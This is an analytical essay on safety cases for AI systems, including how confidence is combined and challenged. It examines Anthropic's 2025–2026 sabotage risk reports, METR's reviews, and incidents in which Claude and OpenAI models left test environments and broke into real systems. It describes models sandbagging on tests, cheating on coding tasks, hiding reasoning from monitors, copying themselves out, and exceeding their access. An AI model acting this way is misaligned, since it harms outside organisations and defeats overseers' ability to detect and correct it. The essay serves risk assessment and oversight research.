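- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the test software counted crashed commands as blocked.
- An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim. If every test database had a correct label, the results may not apply to databases without one.

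The developer has to investigate each defeater. To deal with the missing labels, it could search customers' records for unlabelled databases. If there are none, it has refuted the defeater. If there are some, it has to change the system or the argument, perhaps by making the safeguard check permissions instead of labels, and then repeat the tests. Until it finishes, the challenged claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

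Some doubts will remain. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sorts these by the risk they pose. The developer must resolve any doubt that poses a significant risk on its own. Minor doubts may stay if there are few enough, so ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable but a hundred might not. The developer can ignore negligible doubts however many there are. The aim is a case so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision.

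### Eight defeaters in a cyber safety case

The 2024 template for cyberattack risk, which the UK AI Security Institute helped write, names eight defeaters. One is that a new kind of attack might do damage before anyone monitoring the model could respond. Another is that a developer might be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model. Goemans and colleagues also worry that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises the model does badly on, or that a model might hide its abilities.

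Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they suggest adding probabilities as future work. This gap is notable because Feakins and colleagues list confidence assessment as a characteristic feature of safety cases in older industries.

Barrett and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. They had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which played 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if its answers were close enough.

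The panel first answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's users. This is weak support for its estimates, because a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If 40 per cent of the events happened, a panel that answered "40 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated. This panel did tend to give less extreme answers than the site's users.

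The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent. It gave 19 per cent to the other, that a scheming model would get past the extra training evaluators use to bring out its abilities. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, each answer varied by only a few percentage points. They value this consistency because it lets other people reproduce the figures, but like the agreement among SaferAI's simulated specialists, it is weak evidence of accuracy.

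The questions were also too vague for a probability to mean much. "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is almost certainly true of some attack somewhere, but a safety case depends on whether undisclosed attacks would make its list of dangers inadequate. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to eliminate or reduce most of these defeaters before relying on such a case, so the figures aren't estimates for any finished system.

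They found another difficulty with kinds of attack that nobody has seen. The template relies on monitoring to catch these. If some doubt about the monitoring remains, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the risk from that doubt, but the risk from an attack that nobody can describe is hard to assess. They suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit harm whatever form the attack takes. For the coding agent, that would include backups that the agent can't reach.

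### Combining confidence across claims

Barrett and colleagues also worked out in detail the template's claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depends on monitors noticing the attack within one day, staff revising the safety case within the next five, and the company switching the model off within one more. Each stage has one piece of evidence and one side-claim, and another side-claim is that no time passes between stages. The researchers invented confidence levels of 60 to 90 per cent for these seven items as an illustration.

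They combined the levels in two ways. The *product* method multiplies them, assuming that the items are independent, and gives 17 per cent. The *sum of doubts* method adds up how far each item falls short of certainty. The shortfalls total 150 per cent, so confidence in the claim is zero. This method gives a worst case and doesn't assume independence. To reach 95 per cent by either method, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven items, and a complete safety case has far more items.

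Both methods give a developer a lower score for including an honest doubt in its case than for leaving it out. The score also doesn't reflect how badly a claim fails. Taking the model offline in eight days instead of seven would make the claim false but might do little extra harm. To turn confidence into risk, the developer still needs to estimate what happens if the claim fails, as in the rule from Ord and colleagues. Bloomfield and Rushby take a rule of the same form from guidance for nuclear power plants.

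Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed both methods but no longer recommend either for general use. They now choose a calculation according to how the claims relate to each other. The table shows the results for three claims with confidence levels of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and the links between them are unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
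| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Chain of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| All address the same concerns | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each independently supports the whole claim | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The chain uses 89 per cent for the second claim if the first holds, and 95 per cent for the third if both others hold. The same three claims can therefore justify anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent, and a developer who wanted a high figure could describe its arguments as independent. In the seven-day example, each stage depends on the one before, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying was correct after all; the result was low because the inputs were low.

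The last row shows why independent arguments are valuable. In one study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes, physicists argued that any black holes it created would quickly decay. If they didn't, known physics suggested that they couldn't lose their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument still applies if the ones before it fail.

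The independence may be doubtful. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that software has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. But the developer is only 90 per cent sure that they are independent, so the method multiplies 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent and gives 89.5 per cent. That is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone, though adding a second argument shouldn't reduce confidence. If the developer instead uses the 95 per cent from testing when the two aren't independent, the overall confidence is about 99 per cent.

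A third option is to use no number. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which covers vehicles and similar machines, lets reviewers deal with defeaters until none seems significant and then describe their confidence as "adequate".

Many practitioners would prefer to make a safety case in words rather than numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one a positive view. But one reviewer may use "adequate" to mean 90 per cent and another to mean 99.99 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to a serious failure. Numbers can mislead people too, and they also recall that NASA's managers trusted unjustified figures before the Challenger accident.

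### Methods that give implausible results

The most detailed criticism of numerical confidence comes from two NASA researchers. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Supporters had usually defended a method with one worked example that gave a sensible answer. When Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs, they found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods.

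In one example, a system counts as safe if its designers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence in safety falls only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. Another example averages the confidence in two claims, 95 and 50 per cent, to get 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent with no new evidence.

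Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 checks the logic before anyone calculates confidence, so reviewers would reject a case whose list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete. Their method would also multiply the result by the confidence in the list, which would bring it close to zero. They call the splitting example contrived, because each of the ten smaller pieces of evidence should be given less confidence than the whole.

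The reply works for extreme cases but is less convincing when reviewers are 70 per cent sure of a claim and have to decide, before any calculation starts, whether to count it as true. It also doesn't answer the main objection. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies showing that a method gives trustworthy results, and avoiding their counterexamples is a much weaker test.

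The numbers are easier to defend when used to compare options. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues calculated that refuting a doubt about slow detection would raise confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, while refuting a doubt about the company's willingness to switch the model off would raise it only to 20 per cent. This difference is a reason to work on detection first, even if nobody trusts the 17 per cent figure itself.

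One proposed score for ranking defeaters adds the probability that a defeater is correct to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divides by the effort required. With equal weights, a very likely defeater that hardly affects the main claim can still rank near the top. Multiplying the probability by the confidence gained would avoid this.

### Cases written to confirm safety

Other critics worry more about the people who write safety cases than about the calculations. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of finding hazards, has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. They look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather have them look for ways the system could be unsafe.

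The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but in 2009 the Nimrod Review, an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case had missed the design flaws behind the accident. The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork rather than as a search for faults.

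One accident isn't enough to show that safety cases usually fail, and Haddon-Cave recommended improving them rather than abandoning them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand. Barrett and colleagues accept that the danger applies to AI. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to interpret its evidence favourably, and choosing tests that the model is likely to fail can make it seem to lack a dangerous ability.

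### Challengers and a written case for danger

To counter this bias, Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism. First, the team that writes the case looks for its own mistakes, using pre-mortems and checklists. Colleagues who had no part in writing it then look for more, and finally outsiders do the same. The team revises the case after each round. In one example they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident. Someone involved partly credited the discovery to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

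They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely cancel out. This comparison is optimistic because a trial has a judge or jury with no stake in the result, whereas the executives who decide on a release may want it to go ahead. Challengers may also have less time and information than the developer, or rely on the same misleading tests. OpenAI's rules partly address this by requiring a dissenting report and giving several leaders a veto, and outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's risk reports.

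A challenger can go further and write a full case that the system is dangerous. Ord and colleagues suggest that a "red" team try to demonstrate a risk while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively, and that each team repeatedly criticise the other's work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced the method, proposes countercases alongside the main case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends them to reduce confirmation bias.

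For the coding agent, the top claim of a case for danger might be "The agent will make at least one concealed deletion in its first month." Every step would need evidence, just as in the developer's case. A case for danger has an advantage over a list of separate objections, because doubts that look minor alone may be serious together. A reviewer might separately accept that some databases have no labels and that the agent sometimes works on nearly full disks. The case for danger would show how an agent short of space could delete an unlabelled database without the safeguard or the report revealing it.

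People who argue that a system is dangerous are also subject to bias, and a vivid story can make their claim seem more likely than it is. They should therefore state their steps in a form that the developer can test. Suppose they argue that one customer run in 200 involves a renamed copy of protected data, a situation that never appeared in the tests, and that the agent makes a concealed deletion in 2 per cent of those runs. Multiplying these figures gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is the rate the developer had assumed if its tests were unrealistic. The developer can check the first figure in its logs and the second with a few hundred new tests, then replace its assumed rate with a measured one.

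## Judging a finished case by Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. No model has done so yet, so the company, like the coding agent's developer, has to argue about a failure that has never been observed, but with much more at stake. Outsiders have criticised the reports in detail, and a group of incidents in the summer of 2026 tested some of the reports' claims.

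### Four ratings in ten months

Anthropic (2025) started with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It assessed *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model, acting by itself in ways its developer would reject, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The case relied on three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
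- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next, though it might still misbehave in rare situations.

Later reports covered more capable models.

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Between February and August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
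| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The rating stayed the same from October to February, although the first of the three claims had weakened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes Opus 4.6 as highly capable, if not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Better safeguards may have made up for this, but readers can't check because Anthropic attaches no numbers to its ratings. In the pilot, Anthropic explained that nobody understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. It then rated Mythos Preview "very low, but higher", which shows that the risk can grow while the label stays "very low".

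The definition of the event also changed. In February, Anthropic counted harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as well as harm from bad aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers only misalignment, not honest mistakes. The August rating is higher even though it covers a narrower event, so the risk as defined in February may have risen by more than the difference between the two ratings.

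### How the August argument works

The August report lists eight pathways to catastrophe. Two involve a model weakening safety research, either by holding back effort across many tasks or by undermining particular projects. In two more, a model helps future misaligned models through hidden weaknesses in code or their training data. A model could also copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. In the last two, a model interferes with research at another AI developer or with decisions in a major government.

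Anthropic defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards have done their work. It first sets aside harm by any unlisted pathway, which Claim 7 says is low, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, which Claim 8 says is low. It divides the rest into three kinds:

- *Known misalignment* is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
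- *Unknown pervasive misalignment* would appear across such a broad range of inputs that tests should reveal it.
- *Unknown context-dependent misalignment* would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each kind, the risk is

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

This equation is true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on the values. Anthropic gives those in words.

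| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low, combined with expected harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Multiplying estimates given in words makes their vagueness worse. For known misalignment, taking "low" to mean one tenth in both places gives 1 per cent of a full catastrophe, while taking it to mean one hundredth gives 0.01 per cent.

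Adding the terms causes a different problem. A sum can't be smaller than its largest part, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is low, the total is at least low. Yet Anthropic suggests that its arguments would probably still justify "very low", and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, points out this inconsistency.

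### What depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately get around oversight without leaving signs. This claim supports most of the values in the equation, though it doesn't appear there itself. Anthropic has seen no severe hidden misalignment, which is reassuring only if such misalignment would have left signs.

The support for Claim 3 illustrates how much depends on this. Anthropic offers four reasons to think that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

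- Earlier models with similar training showed nothing of the kind.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were conspicuous.
- Training would be unlikely to produce bad behaviour that first appeared after release.
- Anthropic's own alignment tests found none.

Anthropic judges that each argument makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Four independent arguments, each with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, would all be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But a model that could hide its aims would defeat both the first and last arguments, and probably weaken the other two.

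Suppose, using invented figures, that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and a 30 per cent chance that safeguards fail to contain it, which gives a risk of 0.03 per cent. If Claim 1 is false, the two figures might be 5 and 90 per cent, which gives 4.5 per cent. A reviewer who sees a 10 per cent chance that Claim 1 is false should then put the overall risk at about 0.5 per cent. That is about 16 times the risk if Claim 1 is true, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the claim is false. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did, and the first limitation it lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

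The evidence for Claim 1 is that models do badly when tested on reasoning without showing it, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. The pilot report had similar evidence, including a test in which Opus 4 had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the task. Anthropic admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's full ability.

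Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but objects that a model with covert capabilities might use them to recognise these tests and deliberately do badly. The pilot has a reasonable answer, which is that Opus 4 would have had to reliably recognise each test without any written sign of doing so, and give no hint of its motive anywhere else. That would be hard for a model that makes frequent obvious errors but easier for a better one, so the answer gets weaker with each release. Before the pilot was final, Anthropic had already seen warning signs in two newer models that recognised tests.

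### Narrow circumstances

Claim 4 covers misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and Anthropic is less confident about it than about Claim 3. Anthropic supports the claim mainly with experience from earlier models. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe this way, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so.

Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. The model could misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a chance to gain a great deal. In the first case, it might misbehave in most real use and still never do so in a test. The division therefore sorts problems by how easily tests would find them, more than by how much harm they could do.

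An experiment in the August report supports the concern. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. The model often cheated on impossible coding tasks, but significantly less when the researchers presented the task as a test for cheating. It looked well behaved when nothing suggested a score or a grader. The experiment shows that a strong tendency can be nearly invisible in the wrong tests, but not how often such a tendency arises by itself, because the researchers created this one on purpose.

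Training can also make a test less reliable. Anthropic asked Claude to review the risk assessment, and according to Mowshowitz, one of Claude's concerns was that earlier training had repeatedly included transcripts about models that fake good behaviour. A model trained on such transcripts may do well on related tests without being safer elsewhere. Anthropic considers this unlikely to have distorted its results much.

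### Whether eight pathways are enough

Claim 7 has to cover every route to catastrophe that isn't on the list. Anthropic argues for it by saying that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause harm, and that it has reasons to expect each of the eight pathways to be unlikely or controllable.

Mowshowitz objects that a developer's success against dangers it has listed is weak evidence of how it would handle those it hasn't. The developer built its defences with the eight pathways in mind. Success on the list would be better evidence if Anthropic had designed its safeguards first and someone else had then drawn up the pathways. The next section of such a case could include that exercise, which would take modest effort.

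The list's history also gives some reason for caution. The pilot listed nine pathways, including one in which a model leaks the company's secrets to harm it. Anthropic said it was less able to rule out this pathway than any other, though it was also the furthest from a catastrophe. The February and August lists contain only the other eight, so nothing was added over ten months in which models became far more capable. That could mean the first list was nearly complete, or that the same people kept looking in the same places. The experiments with pruned fault trees showed that a list with important branches missing can look just as complete as a full one.

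Claim 6 is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. But if such misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, tests that should have found it have already failed. Mowshowitz argues that the safeguards would probably fail too. The share left unmitigated has to be estimated for a world in which Anthropic is badly wrong about its own models, and "somewhat low" seems optimistic there.

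### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed the reports, starting with the pilot. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and revised the pilot in response to comments. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team also reviewed the pilot.

Reviewers may accept a rating but reject the argument for it, or find the evidence clear without endorsing the rating. In a separate report, Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. That finding concerns how well Anthropic presented its evidence, and a reviewer could agree with it while thinking the risk was higher than Anthropic's rating.

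The February section on automated research is a clearer case. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of the section and an updated one that took account of planned changes. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, since a poor argument can have a true conclusion, as the collider case showed. But a safety case that fails in this way hasn't met its burden of proof.

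In November, METR reviewed the corresponding August section, with much more access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Anthropic thought they had not. The threshold is reached when automated research doubles the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic plans to have stronger protections ready by then. This disagreement matters most for what Anthropic should do next, and someone who read only that METR agreed with "low" would miss it.

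The terms of a review affect how much weight it deserves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, the right of veto means the public might never see the harshest reviews. METR's criticism of the February section was published, which is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't block unwelcome findings.

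### Incidents in the summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it published on 30 July, reports three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

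The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and nobody noticed at the time. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. The staff presumably had little reason to look for damage to real systems, since they believed the tests were isolated. The search began only because another company had found a problem.

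In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 35 per cent.

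Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's three cases as evidence against the report's central assumption, which is that Anthropic would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. Anthropic had failed to notice that models in about 141,000 test runs could have reached the internet and that three of them had broken into real systems.

### What the transcript searches found

The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. There were three incidents among them, or about 1 in 47,000. Someone who read 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had only a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of the three, even though the models made no known attempt to hide what they did. Occasional human checks are therefore almost useless for catching events this rare.

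This search was also incomplete. Because there were so many records and Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside organisation's real systems in January 2026.

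Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, which is also the rate that the coding agent's developer tolerates. The rate in the first search was over 2,500 times higher. The larger search's rate is low mainly because in most of its transcripts the model had no way to reach a real system. That rate is of very little use for judging a model that does have access, and the institute's 9 in 43 runs may be closer to the true rate. That comparison is rough, since the institute tested one model on one kind of exercise and counted a broader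 range of actions.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. A method that misses half of all incidents would still have a 6 per cent chance of finding all four. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Other kinds of incident could be harder to spot. For example, a concealed deletion inside the company's own network might show no sign of internet access and so never reach the second stage. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts also risks a shared blind spot, though these incidents were not subtle.

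### Which claims the incidents affect

The incidents hardly weaken Claim 1 itself, which is about whether a model can avoid leaving signs. The models left clear evidence in their transcripts. But the reassurance Anthropic draws from Claim 1 also requires someone to see the signs, and the argument failed because nobody read that evidence.

The argument relies on Claim 5 for that condition. Anthropic argues that a model would need several attempts to cause most kinds of catastrophic harm, that some attempts would be monitored, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then prevent the harm. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about two times in three. The incidents are evidence against the middle two steps, at least for test environments. Anthropic monitors ordinary work inside the company more extensively, so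 the incidents aren't direct evidence that monitoring would fail there. But that monitoring has weak points too. Mowshowitz notes that a filter which cuts false alarms about 185-fold also discarded most of the real problems in two of Anthropic's own trials.

Claim 2, about known misalignment, holds up better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two flaws in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both flaws in earlier documents, so the kind of misbehaviour was familiar, and the harm fell far short of a catastrophe, as Claim 2 predicts. But the models had since gained the skill and access to act on these flaws against real targets. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the institute's test when it published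 the August report, so Claim 2 did not take the most frequent misbehaviour into account.

Claim 7 depends on whether the list would have led anyone to expect these events. None of the eight pathways describes a model attacking an unrelated company because somebody connected a test to the internet by mistake. Anthropic could fairly reply that the list covers catastrophes and that these incidents weren't catastrophic. But the fifth pathway, in which a model copies itself to outside computers, would require the model to get out of a controlled environment, and a configuration error had already made that possible. Mowshowitz also argues that the list concentrates on deliberate sabotage, while much of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of models pursuing something else.

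The fourth incident also affects the February report, because it took place in January with an early version of the model that report covered. When Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", its records already contained a relevant failure. That failure would have undermined the argument that the company's experience with its models had been free of serious surprises, though one such incident would not have shown that catastrophe was likely.

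### Was "low" the right update?

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its risk rating because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the lowest defensible rating and leans towards "medium", but admits that nobody has defined the difference between the two.

Invented figures can at least show how large an update such incidents might justify. Suppose that in the spring a reviewer was 80 per cent sure that Anthropic would notice nine in ten cases of serious misbehaviour, and otherwise expected it to notice three in ten. The reviewer then learns that Anthropic missed the break-ins. Because the break-ins share a cause, it is safest to count them as one miss. A miss is seven times as likely if Anthropic notices only three in ten cases, so the reviewer's confidence in the nine-in-ten figure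 falls from 80 to 36 per cent, and the average share they expect Anthropic to notice falls from 78 to 52 per cent.

The lower detection rate raises the risk in two ways. If the reviewer gave a severe hidden tendency a 10 per cent chance before any testing, the earlier formula for a clean record gives 2.4 per cent with the old detection rate and 5.1 per cent with the new one. The chance that staff would also miss the resulting harm rises from 22 to 48 per cent. Together, these changes increase the risk almost fivefold. Counting the four break-ins as four independent misses would make the total increase nearly tenfold.

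These figures support raising the rating by about one step, if each step represents a factor of five to ten. The true update could be smaller, because most of the August argument relies on different monitoring from the kind that failed, and because Anthropic has since tightened its security. A rating of "medium" would need different evidence, such as a model hiding what it did or working towards a lasting aim of its own, and the Claude incidents provide little of either. But "very low" would be hard to defend after those incidents, even without the inconsistency over Claim 8.

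Part of the change should also count as a correction to the earlier estimate. Anthropic made such a correction for biological weapons in August, when it changed its February rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". The models had already posed at least that much risk in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that filters meant to stop models from helping with such weapons had not covered contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The February argument had relied on these filters while they were partly switched off, and more careful estimates of the other terms would not have revealed this.

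Verbal ratings make it hard to tell afterwards whether an estimate was wrong. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, likewise urged that policymakers have reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do.

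Anthropic could make its next report easier to test by predicting smaller events, so that its predictions could fail without a catastrophe. For instance, it could state how many cases of unauthorised access it expects to find in the next 100 million transcripts, how many of those its monitors should catch within a day, and what result would move the rating to "medium".
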